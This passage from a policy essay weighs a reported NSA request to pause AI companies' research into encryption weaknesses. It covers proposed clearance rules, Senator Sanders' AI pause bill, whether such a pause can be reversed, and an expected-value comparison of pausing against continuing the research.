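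The pause also may not remain a single act. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and let the agency see significant findings first. Officials may never adopt these rules, but they would turn a temporary request into a permanent system, much as guidelines and approvals were added to the Shin Bet's exceptions.

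Unlike haste, a pause leaves safety review in place, but it may still suspend other protections. A company might get no notice, no published reasons and no chance to object, and the public might not learn about the pause for weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work, because it has a strong interest in encryption. That interest is a good reason to give officials a say, but not to exempt their decisions from outside checks.

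Senator Bernie Sanders made a much broader argument in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). A bill he introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. If AI itself is the emergency, it has no obvious end, like the Pentagon's race. The evidence about encryption cannot support a pause on all advanced AI, just as the missile question could not support "all lawful uses". However, Sanders asked Congress to pass a law, which its members can debate and amend in public, while the NSA made its request in secret.

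### Is a pause easier to reverse?

The best reason to treat a pause more leniently is that officials can end it. If they stop the research for a month and then discover that the danger was small, the researchers can start again, whereas a company that publishes a method for breaking encryption can't take it back from attackers. When people are unsure which choice is the mistake, it is often sensible to make the one they can reverse, provided they use the time to learn more.

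But some losses from a pause are permanent. The weaknesses have always existed, so a hostile state might find them while American researchers wait. It could then read messages it copied years earlier, and ending the pause would not make them secret again. The companies said in their joint statement that they look for weaknesses partly because early discovery gives defenders time to act.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applied to cryptography and Chinese laboratories kept working, two months would use up about two-thirds of the lead. The proposed rules might also require the many foreign researchers at American AI companies to get exemptions to continue their work. The second source said that some could lose access to their own work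 if the government classified it.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA's reported proposal of a small dedicated team is a compromise between her position and stopping the research entirely. The proposal is a kind of staged access for research, but it would leave out many of the experts best able to check the results. Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that subtle attacks can be hard to verify, and that even a computer-checked proof often needs human experts to confirm that it proves the right thing.

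Reversibility alone does not settle whether to pause the research. Suppose each month of research carries a 2 per cent chance that someone steals a dangerous method, which would do 100 units of harm, for an expected loss of 2 units. Suppose it also has a 5 per cent chance of giving a warning worth 30 units, for an expected gain of 1.5 units. Pausing is then better by only half a unit a month.

As organizations replace their old encryption, a stolen method does less harm. Once that harm falls below 75 units, the pause does more harm than it prevents. This assumes that warnings stay equally valuable because the research also tests the new algorithms. Officials would therefore need to repeat the calculation as the replacement proceeds. The first half of 2027 would be a sensible time, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems then, although many hospitals, banks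 and governments will probably take longer.
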